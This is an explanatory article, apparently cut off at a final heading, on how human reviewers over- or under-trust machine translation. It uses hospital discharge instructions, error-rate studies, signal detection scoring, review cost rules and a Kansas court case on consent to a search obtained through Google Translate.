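# Human review of machine translation: when reviewers trust it too much or too little

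## What does it mean to trust a machine translation the right amount?

Machine translation (MT) is text or speech translated by software, including large language models, and not yet edited by a person. Hospitals, courts and public services use it when nobody who speaks both languages is available, and someone then has to decide whether the output is good enough to act on. For example, an emergency doctor in the United States may be sending home a patient who reads only Chinese. The doctor, who reads no Chinese, has run the English discharge instructions through Google Translate and can hand over the result, hold it back, or look for someone able to check it. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on aids for such decisions, in which 65 physicians chose between handing over a translation and holding it back.

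The reviewer is whoever makes this decision, professional or not. The English text is the source and the Chinese text is the target. Fluency is how natural and well formed the target reads, and adequacy is how fully and correctly it carries the meaning of the source. A translation can be very fluent and still carry none of the source's meaning. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, retell a case from an earlier study of discharge instructions. The English instruction was for the patient to hold the kidney medicine until speaking to the kidney doctor. The Chinese translation was an instruction to keep taking it, which is wrong but sounds just as sensible.

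That is a critical error, one that could cause serious harm if someone acted on it. Many errors are milder. Of the 28 translated sentences in the 2023 experiment, three bilingual physicians judged 13 inadequate but rated only nine as carrying moderate or greater clinical risk. A reviewer may therefore need to judge both whether a translation is correct and whether it is dangerous.

### Who can check what

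The doctor reads only the source, but knows what the patient has to understand and how bad a misunderstanding would be, and may notice that "hold" is a risky word to machine-translate. The doctor can't judge the fluency or adequacy of the Chinese directly, and has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a back-translation (the Chinese machine-translated back into English) or a score from quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) studied people in the same position outside medicine, English speakers deciding whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass to a neighbour.

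The patient reads only the translation, so they can notice when it is garbled or contradicts itself, but not when a clear, coherent sentence differs from what the doctor wrote. Someone who reads "keep taking the kidney medicine" has no reason to object unless the doctor said something different in person. An official who reads a foreigner's letter in translation is in the same position. Researchers know less about these target-only readers. Ki and colleagues recruited only source readers and left target-only readers for a future study, noting that back-translation wouldn't suit them because it produces text in the language they don't know.

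Only a reviewer who reads both languages can compare the two texts and judge adequacy directly, and even that reviewer's judgment is imperfect. When Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual annotators to label 40 translations as shareable or not, agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.449, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), and the researchers kept the 20 examples on which agreement was high. The three bilingual physicians in the discharge study had to meet to settle their differences over clinical risk. A bilingual receptionist may see that a drug instruction has changed without knowing whether the change matters.

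The same person may be able to check a translation for one patient but not for the next. Deng and colleagues interviewed a surgeon who used Google Translate to look for the right word in Spanish but avoided it for every other language, because the surgeon could tell whether the output was correct only in Spanish.

*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* begins its main argument by saying that research on trust in machine learning has mostly studied people who know the field in which they are deciding, or who can at least fall back on general knowledge. A radiologist with a software assistant, for example, can still look at the scan. But people usually turn to MT because they are not fluent in one of the two languages, so they often can't understand the output, let alone judge whether it is right. If so, findings about how experts weigh a machine's advice may not apply to MT users. Experience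 won't necessarily teach them when to trust MT either, because a doctor who hands over a wrong translation may never find out that it was wrong.

The argument seems sound for readers who know only the source or only the target language, but it is easy to overstate. A doctor who can't read the translation still has a lot of other expertise. The 20 clinicians interviewed for the paper, all in the United States, had also found ways around the problem, mostly while working with human interpreters. They used simpler words, watched the patient's face, had the interpreter repeat back what had been conveyed, and asked patients to restate the plan in their own words, which is known as teach-back. Teach-back combines the doctor's knowledge of the source with the patient's knowledge of the target, but with MT the patient's answer has to come back through the same software. The clinicians described these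 methods in interviews, which did not test whether the methods catch errors.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) says that lay users tend not to understand how machine translation fails or how complicated translation is. Someone who thinks of translation as swapping words one for one will not know what can go wrong.

### Trust, reliance, and reliance on what

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Trust is an attitude in which a person expects the system to help reach some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system produces. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but so do time pressure, effort and the lack of an alternative.

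The clinicians' interviews show that reliance on machine translation can differ from trust in it. A family physician who had very little trust in Google Translate described using it "out of sheer desperation" on early-morning rounds, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter of a rarer language. A nephrologist would not use it for patient consent, partly because nobody would back up a doctor who had depended on it. A better translation would not remove that worry, which is about who is responsible for the decision.

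Experimenters can observe what reviewers do but have to infer their attitudes, so it helps to define over-trust and under-trust by actions. Over-trust is using a translation that the reviewer should have corrected or withheld. Under-trust is withholding, rewriting or ignoring a translation that was good enough for its purpose. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the output's actual reliability, so that the reviewer uses good translations and corrects or withholds bad ones.

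Lee and See distinguish calibration, meaning how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, from resolution, meaning how finely that trust separates the system's better performance from its worse. Suppose a system gets 80% of sentences right, and a doctor believes each sentence has an 80% chance of being right. The doctor's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is useless for deciding which sentences to stop because it doesn't rise and fall with the quality of each one. Resolution also matters across languages. Deng and colleagues warn that users who move from a language with plenty of training data to one with little may keep their old level of trust.

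Aids complicate the picture, because the reviewer now has two machines to rely on or not. Imagine that quality-estimation software flags a perfectly good translation as doubtful and the doctor, who was about to hand it over, puts it in the bin. The doctor has over-relied on the aid and under-trusted the translation, both in one act. If the software passes a dangerous translation and the doctor goes along with it, the doctor has over-relied on the aid and over-trusted the translation. (This does happen. The quality-estimation system in the experiment with physicians gave its top label to two of the nine translations with moderate or greater risk.)

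Anyone reading a figure for "over-reliance" needs to check what people were relying on. Ki and colleagues had participants decide once without an aid and again with one. They counted a change from a correct decision to an incorrect one as over-reliance, and a failure to change an incorrect decision as under-reliance. Both measure reliance on the aid rather than on the translation. A participant who turns against a good translation because of a misleading aid is therefore counted as over-relying, even though the result is that a patient or neighbour never receives a useful text. Ki and colleagues also explain why simpler measures from other fields fit badly here. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend answers the same question the user faces, so a researcher can count how often the two agree. An MT system only produces a text, and the user still has to decide whether it is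 fit to share.

### Two reviewers with the same score

Both experiments score decisions in the same way. The correct decision is to share a translation that bilingual judges approved and to withhold one that they did not. Accuracy is then the share of decisions that are correct:

Accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions

Reviewers also state their confidence in each decision, *c*, from 1 to 5. Confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA) adds that confidence for a correct decision and subtracts it for an incorrect one:

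CWA = the mean of ±*c*/5, with plus for a correct decision and minus for an incorrect one

The score ranges from −1 (always wrong and fully confident) to +1 (always right and fully confident). Mehandru and colleagues chose it because a confident mistake should count more than a hesitant one, which is reasonable when a translation gets a dose wrong.

Suppose two reviewers check the same ten translated sentences, of which eight are correct and two are wrong. Reviewer A accepts all ten. Reviewer B rejects both wrong sentences and two of the correct ones. Both reviewers state a confidence of 4 every time.

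| | Good, used | Good, withheld | Wrong, used | Wrong, withheld | Accuracy | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Reviewer B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 0.48 |

Reviewers A and B each made eight correct decisions, worth +0.8 apiece, and two incorrect ones, worth −0.8 apiece. Both therefore score 4.8 over ten sentences, an average of 0.48 per sentence, even though A sent two wrong instructions home with patients and B sent none.

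The solution is to report two error rates separately: the share of wrong translations that the reviewer accepted (100% for A, zero for B) and the share of good translations that the reviewer rejected (zero for A, 25% for B). Accuracy combines the two, so it also depends on how many of the translations are wrong. With these error rates, if half the sentences are wrong, as in the study by Ki and colleagues, A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 87.5%. If only 2% are wrong, A's accuracy rises to 98% and B's falls to 75.5%.

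A reviewer who is right more often than not can raise their expected CWA just by claiming more confidence. Someone who is right 60% of the time has an expected CWA of 0.12 if they always report a confidence of 3, and 0.20 if they always report 5, even though 5 overstates a 60% chance of being right. A rise in CWA can therefore come from better decisions or only from higher stated confidence, so reports of CWA should include plain accuracy and the two error rates.

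Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two properties of a reviewer that accuracy combines. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the ability to tell bad translations from good ones, and it is zero when the reviewer can't tell them apart. The criterion, or response bias, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting a translation. In the usual version of the theory, *d′* = *z*(share of bad translations rejected) − *z*(share of good translations rejected), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

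Suppose two more reviewers each check 100 bad translations and 100 good ones. The strict reviewer stops 93 of the bad and 31 of the good, while the lenient one stops 69 of the bad and 7 of the good. Both have a *d′* of about 2, and both are right 81% of the time. They differ only in how readily they reject a translation, so 31 bad translations get past the lenient reviewer and 7 get past the strict one. Reviewer A said yes to everything, and we can't tell from those ten decisions whether A can't distinguish good from bad or can but has a very high threshold for rejecting a translation. Training might help in the first case, and a stern warning about the consequences might be enough in the second.

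Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this split for human oversight of AI in general, on the grounds that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies reporting performance and agreement with the machine can miss a shift in how much evidence people demand. An aid for translation reviewers might therefore make them better at telling good translations from bad, or just more suspicious of all of them. For example, a red banner saying "this may contain errors" on every printout would stop more bad translations but also more good ones, and would not help the doctor tell them apart.

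### When is it worth checking?

Leaning towards yes isn't a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, finds that a neutral leaning is best when person and machine are about equally accurate, and that accepting more of the advice helps when the machine is more accurate. That result is about accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states the more general principle from signal detection theory that the best criterion depends on how good or bad each outcome is. Reviewer B's two mistakes are better than Reviewer A's if a wrong instruction does more harm than a missing one, which is probably true for discharge instructions but may not be for a museum leaflet.

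The same reasoning yields a rule for whether to review at all. Let *p* be the chance that a translation contains a harmful error, *H* the cost if someone acts on that error, and *R* the cost of a review. Using the translation unreviewed costs *pH* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, assuming for the moment that the review catches every harmful error and that putting one right costs little. Unreviewed use is the cheaper option when *pH* < *R*, that is, when

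*p* < *R* ÷ *H*

Deng and colleagues stress that whether to rely on a translation depends heavily on its use. One way to make sense of this is to compare the cost of a review with the expected cost of skipping it. Suppose a review costs $40. If a harmful error in a medication instruction costs $40,000, a doctor should skip the review only when the chance of such an error is below one in a thousand. If the text is a question to a hotel and an error costs $100, a traveler can skip the review whenever the chance of an error is below 40%.

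Factories have used a rule of this form for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming's version, in which a factory inspects every incoming part if the defect rate is above the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a later repair, and otherwise inspects none. In one example, a television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate is 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted money. In another, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, which is twice the break-even rate, so the store was right to check them all.

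Translation strains the rule in a couple of places. A reviewer is not a circuit tester, and the doctor who reads no Chinese may catch few errors or stop many good translations. Let *d* be the share of harmful errors that a review stops, *f* the share of harmless translations that it stops by mistake, and *W* the cost of withholding one of those (a patient who goes home with nothing in writing, say). Review is then worth its price only when

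*d* × *p* × *H* > *R* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *W*

Both error rates enter the calculation, which is another reason to measure them separately. If *d* is close to zero, a review is a waste of money however high the stakes. The doctor then needs a different reviewer, an aid that raises *d*, or an interpreter, and should not simply hand the translation over without review.

The other difficulty in applying Deming's rule is *p*, the average defect rate. Papadakis, who examined the rule against manufacturing cases in a 1985 article, calls it a critical assumption that the factory monitors its process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspection station. The doctor has no such guarantee, and MT quality varies with the language pair and the dialect, and from one sentence to the next. A decent quality score would help by sorting sentences into groups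 with a lower and a higher *p*, and the doctor could then apply the rule to each group. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* reaches a similar conclusion for a person aided by a detector, who does best with a looser criterion for identifying a problem after an alarm and a stricter one without an alarm.

Sometimes a law or hospital policy requires a qualified person to check the text, whatever the result of the sum. (Mehandru and colleagues told their physicians to ignore lawsuits and regulations.) When doctors are free to choose, they need an estimate of *p* for the specific language and kind of text, which a figure for the system's general quality doesn't provide.

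## How often are translations of safety-critical text wrong, and what happens when nobody checks them?

A doctor deciding whether a translation needs a review has to estimate *p*, the chance of a harmful error. Researchers have counted such errors most often in hospital discharge instructions. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, 2019) ran 100 sets of emergency department instructions, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate, which Google had overhauled in 2017. Bilingual translators put the Spanish and Chinese back into English. Two clinicians judged whether each sentence still had the right content, two judged how much harm a wrong one could do, and a third settled disagreements.

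Khoong and colleagues found that Google Translate got 92% of sentences right in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Most of the mistakes were harmless, but 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%) could have caused clinically significant or life-threatening harm. The Spanish results were better than those of an older study they cite, which looked at patient-education materials and found 60% accuracy and a serious error rate of 4%.

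These averages cover everything from greetings to drug doses. Among the 82 sentences about medication, 6% of the Spanish translations and 16% of the Chinese ones were potentially harmful. Even the 6% is sixty times the break-even rate for the $40 review in the earlier example. The researchers picked extra instructions with medication changes, so the overall 2% and 8% may be a little high for typical discharges. The clinicians also judged only potential harm and did not track what happened to patients.

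### From a sentence to a page

A patient goes home with a page of sentences, any of which may be the bad one. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of a harmful error, and an error in one makes an error in the next no more likely, then for a page of *n* sentences

Chance of at least one harmful error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the Spanish rate, where 98% of sentences are translated safely, a ten-sentence page has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing a dangerous error. At the Chinese rate, where 92% are translated safely, the chance is about 57% (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

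Errors probably aren't independent, though. A doctor typing in a hurry will produce several bad sentences on the same page, and when errors cluster, the same number of them affects fewer pages. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) counted errors by both passage and document, so we can see how far off the formula is.

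The researchers took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024 and divided them into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated everything into four languages. Other professional translators scored the results without knowing which were machine translations, and pediatricians rescored errors when these scorers were unsure of the clinical effect. The table gives the share of texts with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

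| | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The instructions averaged 4.35 sections each. Using the machine's error rate per section, the formula predicts at least one error in 26% of the Spanish instructions, 90% of the Vietnamese and 96% of the Chinese. The actual figures were 24%, 82% and 88%, so the formula's estimates are a little high. Clustered errors would cause this, and so would differences in document length, which ranged from 76 to 1,177 words. The 18% and 57% above are therefore probably somewhat too high, but still a fair guide.

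The 52% for Chinese is not directly comparable to the 8% that Khoong and colleagues found, because a section usually holds several sentences and an error counted here even if it would only delay care. By the same standard, a fifth of the professionals' Chinese sections also failed, so human translation isn't automatically safe. The gap between machine and professional translation within one language is more useful. There was no gap in Spanish, section by section, but in Somali it was 79 percentage points.

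### Newer systems and rarer languages

Azure AI Translator is a dedicated translation tool. The hospital had also tried a large language model, but its informatics leaders worried that such a model would invent things. Studies of language models have since been fairly encouraging, at least for Spanish. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, a follow-up by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, including Khoong, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian, and the researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* was a pilot study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with interpreters among the reviewers. The one translation flagged for another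 look had a problem with regional vocabulary.

A small sample can make a translation tool look safer than the evidence shows. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had their hospital's medical translators score translations by ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The translators found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian and Portuguese, and none from ChatGPT-4. But the study used only four sets of instructions, so the result for ChatGPT-4 is based on just 12 translations. A tool that made such an error in 22% of its translations would still have about a 5% chance of producing 12 without one.

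Machine translation tends to be least accurate for languages with little online text for a system to learn from. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers of seven languages to judge translations of 20 common discharge phrases. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy in that study was 94% for Spanish, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian.

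ChatGPT-4o was still weak at Armenian in a test reported by Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*. In the test, 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations of 20 children's discharge instructions in six languages without knowing who or what had produced each one. ChatGPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. These ratings can't be converted into a rate of harmful errors. In a small trial that Jue, a physician, ran with interpreters at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, both ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsense and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

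The pattern has exceptions, so how common a language is does not reliably predict *p*. Bengali is usually counted among the languages with little online text, yet Brewster and colleagues' raters scored ChatGPT-4o's Bengali translations about the same as the professionals'. Carreras Tartak, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested 26 languages and found an overall error rate of 5%. Five languages scored below 90%: Amharic, Oromo and Yoruba, but also French and Portuguese. The reviewers described themselves as fluent and answered yes-or-no questions about three invented hospital visits, so the French result may have more to do with the reviewers than with the software, though it may also be real. A hospital that wants to know *p* for its own translations will have to test its own languages on its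 own kind of text.

Published tests also lag well behind the software. Wu and colleagues' paper came out in April 2026 but tested the versions available in September 2024. Current models may well do better, but how much better they do in Somali or Armenian is unknown.

Nearly all of this evidence is about discharge instructions. Comparable counts for consent forms, court papers and asylum statements seem to be missing. The hospital rates are a poor substitute because a statement to an asylum officer is a different kind of text and can be much longer, which makes an error more likely. At Khoong's Spanish rate of 2% per sentence, a statement of 100 sentences would have an 87% chance of containing at least one serious error.

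### What the errors look like

The Chinese mistranslation of "hold the kidney medicine" comes from Khoong and colleagues' sample. The Spanish translation was also wrong and read as an instruction to keep the medication. The clinicians rated both errors life-threatening. In hospital English "hold" means stop, but the software used the everyday meaning. This reverses the instruction, just as dropping "not" from "do not drive for 24 hours" would.

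Sometimes a translation keeps most of the content but loses the connections between its parts. One doctor told a patient to see a primary care doctor tomorrow for refills, and to seek immediate care in case of confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. In the Chinese version, those symptoms became the condition for both instructions, so a patient who had them was to see the family doctor for refills tomorrow and also seek treatment immediately.

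Translations of drug lists can get a drug's name, purpose or use wrong. One set of instructions listed ibuprofen, Valium and lidocaine patches. The Chinese translation omitted the word "Valium", so the patient was to take 5 mg of "muscle spasm" every eight hours. It also listed the ibuprofen as a treatment for infection instead of inflammation. The patches were supposed to stay on for 12 hours and off for 12, but in the Spanish translation the patient was to plug in the lidocaine and then turn it off.

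The Seattle translators found similar mistakes. The machine translated a tube that runs through the nose to the stomach as a test tube, in a sentence about checking its position before every feeding. It turned a warning to expect changes in sensation after surgery into a warning about changes in poetry. It also dropped the whole instruction to take the rescue and controller medicines from a plan for a sick child, leaving only "I do not feel good." A parent may well notice that "poetry" is a mistake, but couldn't tell from the translation alone that the medicine instruction is missing.

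Some translation errors start with mistakes in the English text. A clinician in Khoong's sample typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", and Google Translate translated the word as "stain". After adjustment for other sentence features, only spelling and grammar errors were still associated with inaccurate translation, with 2.6 times the odds in both languages. Of the 44 Chinese translations of sentences with such errors, 11 were potentially harmful. Proofreading the English may be the easiest check available, and a doctor who reads no Chinese can still do it.

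### When somebody does check

The discharge study by Brewster and colleagues also had professional linguists correct ChatGPT-4o's drafts. Correcting a text of about 75 words took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes to translate one from scratch. Raters scored the corrected Armenian translations at 3.9, up from 2.4 for the uncorrected drafts and slightly above the 3.6 for translations done entirely by professionals.

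ChatGPT-4o's Somali translations were among its worst, yet the linguists spent only 3.9 minutes on each text, compared with 11.2 minutes for Armenian. The corrected Somali still scored below professional translation for adequacy and fluency. The linguists may have corrected too little, though twenty short texts are too few to establish this. Clearly, though, the amount of checking behind a reviewer's approval can vary.

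A much larger body of reviewed translation comes from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of AI. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post by OKA's founder for the Wikimedia movement, reports a late 2025 comparison of the AI drafts of 119 articles, in ten language pairs, with the versions the translators published. The translators had changed 27% of the AI-generated text. About three-quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of errors altered the meaning.

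That last figure is a share of the errors, not of the sentences, and the post doesn't give enough information to work out how many sentences were false. It also comes from comparing drafts with published articles, so it leaves out any mistake that nobody noticed. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article, including the time translators spent checking facts and citations. Few hospitals could afford that kind of review for a discharge sheet.

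OKA required a full human review of every article and paid by the hour to discourage rushing, but this was not always enough. Wikipedia editors found errors in OKA's translations, which 404 Media then reported in *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*. In a post, OKA's founder concedes that some articles had fabricated citations and that some translators "clearly hadn't read their own output". In the worst case, a translator added material that was not in the source article and cited a page unrelated to the subject. The missing check was a basic one, reading the draft and looking up its references.

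Wikipedia's editors responded by restricting OKA contributors who repeatedly produce bad translations. OKA now tells its contributors to translate a sentence only after checking that the cited sources support it, and it is testing a second language model to compare each translation with its source. The founder, who has a stake in the matter, points out that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. That is somewhat reassuring, but an article can be wrong for a long time before anyone flags it.

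### Unreviewed use at work

Many public servants use machine translation without having anyone review it. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, a survey report by Vieira (2024) for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, focuses on unedited machine translation in health and social care, legal and emergency services, and the police. Of the 2,520 professionals who gave valid answers, 33% had used machine translation at work, most often to talk to someone in person. In those conversations, the speaker can try again if the listener looks confused, which isn't possible with a printed sheet.

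The one-third figure doesn't measure how many decisions were risky, because it counts a nurse who once looked up "good morning" the same as an officer who takes a statement. But the stakes are sometimes high. *AI Translation in UK Public Services*, from the Chartered Institute of Linguists, reports that Vieira later studied 18 social workers in child protection, adult services and mental health. The University of Surrey's *Enhancing Preparedness of Public Services to Manage AI risk in Multilingual Communication* describes staff who often use these tools unaware of the risks, with nobody clearly accountable if something goes wrong.

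Khoong has since argued that the usual comparison, between machine and professional translation, is the wrong one for many patients. In an interview for the UCSF Action Research Center, *Five Questions about Machine Translation*, she cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got written discharge instructions in that language. The others mostly get instructions in English. If so, the risk of a bad translation has to be weighed against the risk that the patient can't read the instructions at all.

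This argument is strong for Spanish, where harmful errors are fairly rare, but much weaker for Somali, at least with a system like the one in Seattle. Patients who can't understand a page of English know it and may ask someone, but patients given a wrong Somali translation may follow it. Khoong recommends considering machine translation for low-risk messages from English into Spanish, and US rules forbid using it without review for critical ones.

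### Consent by Google Translate

Harm from a bad translation usually leaves little trace, because somebody has to discover the error first. Criminal cases are an exception, since defence lawyers have a strong reason to look for errors. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver had agreed to a search that a police officer requested through Google Translate.

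On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed his questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. The trooper asked to search the car, and later testified that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine in the car.

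The trooper recalled typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate renders the first as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which translates back into English as "Can I find the car". *Buscar* means "search" in the sense of searching for something. Another question, probably about Cruz-Zamora's driver's license, seems to have reached him as whether he had a driver for the license. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand.

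The trooper was the only person in a position to review the translation, but he was unable to do so. He told the court he had judged it by the answers, which seemed to fit his questions. He agreed that a live translator would have been more reliable but had not known one was available. Nobody kept a record of what he typed, so the court could not establish which question "yeah, yeah, go" answered.

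Prosecutors argued that the officer had relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish could never tell whether a human interpreter was accurate either. That is a fair point, and it applies to every reviewer who reads only one of the two languages. The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably rely on Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when better options existed. He ruled that the government had not proved consent and excluded the drugs from evidence.

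Other courts have upheld searches on similar facts. A year earlier, as the Kansas opinion recounts, a federal court in Texas accepted a search after an officer used Google Translate to find much the same phrase, *puedo buscar*. But that officer had first asked in English while pointing at his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened it. In Pennsylvania in 2021, according to a legal summary headed *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, a federal court found that some of the translations put to the driver, Ramirez-Mendoza, made no sense and that the government had not proved that she consented. The court still upheld the search under a separate rule for vehicles.

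## Why do people accept wrong translations?

The Kansas trooper judged Google's Spanish by whether the driver's answers seemed to fit, because he had little else to go on. In October 2017, a few weeks after that traffic stop, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them". Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, point out that the officers chose not to consult an Arabic speaker first.

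The main explanation for mistakes like these is that people judge a translation by its fluency because they can't judge its adequacy. An officer who knows no Arabic can still tell whether a translation is well written, and may take that as a sign that it is accurate. If this is right, people should distrust clumsy translations even when they are accurate, and trust fluent ones even when they are wrong.

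### Clumsy errors and misleading ones

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, made an early attempt to measure this. They surveyed an online panel of adults in the United States. Of the 89 who gave usable answers, more than half were unfamiliar with machine translation. Each participant read five translated news passages in sequence, supposedly all from the same system. For each passage, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, and answered a simple comprehension question. They then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their ratings.

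Everyone saw the same good translations in the first three rounds and in the last round. In the fourth round, 29 people saw another good translation and 32 saw a disfluent one, which was hard to read but closer to the original in meaning than in style. The other 28 saw a misleading one, which read fairly well but gave the wrong meaning. All three were real machine translations of the same passage.

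Martindale and Carpuat found that people lost more trust in the system after seeing a disfluent translation than after seeing a misleading one. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered as soon as people saw a good translation again. After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to do the most damage, with a 2016 face-recognition experiment in mind. In that experiment, people who accepted a computer's wrong suggestion lost more trust when they learned of the mistake than people who had rejected it.

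Participants who had read the misleading version trusted it about as much after seeing the human translation (3.11 on average) as before (3.00). Being unable to judge adequacy can't fully explain this, because they now had the correct text to compare it with. Perhaps they didn't compare the two versions closely, or perhaps they didn't care, since nothing depended on the answer. Martindale and Carpuat did not repeat the comprehension question at that point, so they couldn't tell whether participants had realised they were misled.

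This was a pilot study, with one example of each kind of error. The disfluent example was also so bad that half of the people who understood every other passage got its comprehension question wrong. They may have lost trust because they couldn't follow the text rather than because it was badly written. Still, a reader can notice either problem without knowing the source language.

### What makes a translation believable

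In the 2021 study, Martindale and colleagues looked more closely at how readers judge a translation when they can't see the source. They had 63 professional translators rate nearly 2,000 passages from TED talks that neural systems had translated into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first saw only the English and rated its fluency and its "believability", the researchers' term for how likely its meaning was to match the original. Then they saw the source and rated adequacy.

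Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Of the passages with above-average fluency, 93% were also above average for believability, compared with only 10% of the less fluent ones. The raters were language professionals who spent about two minutes on each item, so it seems unlikely that a busy doctor or police officer would do much better.

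Readers also use common sense. "We need a human body. We should eat it" is good English, but the raters didn't believe it. Many wrong translations do make sense, though. One speaker had lost his films in a fire, except for a negative called "Sputnik", which survived because it was downtown. One system translated this as a statement that "putnik" was an interactive film, which a reader has no particular reason to doubt. The raters found this more believable than another version, which was in broken English but kept the name, the location and the fact that nothing had touched the film.

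People had some reason to judge translations by their fluency. Fluency and adequacy had a correlation of 0.69 in this study, so a well-written translation was more likely to be correct.

### When wrong translations are fluent too

Fluency helps a reader tell right translations from wrong ones only if the wrong ones tend to be less fluent. Suppose an older system translates 100 sentences and gets 10 wrong. Of the 90 correct translations, 81 are fluent, and of the 10 wrong ones, 2 are fluent. A reader who accepts only the fluent translations accepts 83, of which 2 (2.4%) are wrong. Now suppose a newer system gets only 5 of the 100 wrong, but all 100 translations are fluent. The same reader accepts them all, and 5% of what they accept is wrong. The newer system makes half as many errors, but the reader accepts more than twice as many wrong translations.

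Those numbers are invented, but the change they describe seems to be real. In a review of earlier research, Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, say that the move to neural systems made translations more fluent but also more likely to be detached from the meaning of the source, and that the problem remains in large language models. Readers seem surprised by how good the writing has become. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 12 of 15 readers of machine-translated literature said they had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to detect. Some readers still complained of choppy sentences, so the clumsiness hasn't vanished, at least in fiction.

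This makes the 2018 result more worrying now than it was at the time. Bad translations were often disfluent then, and people trusted the system less when they saw them. As disfluent translations become rarer, misleading ones make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and those barely affected trust in the pilot.

### The museum experiment

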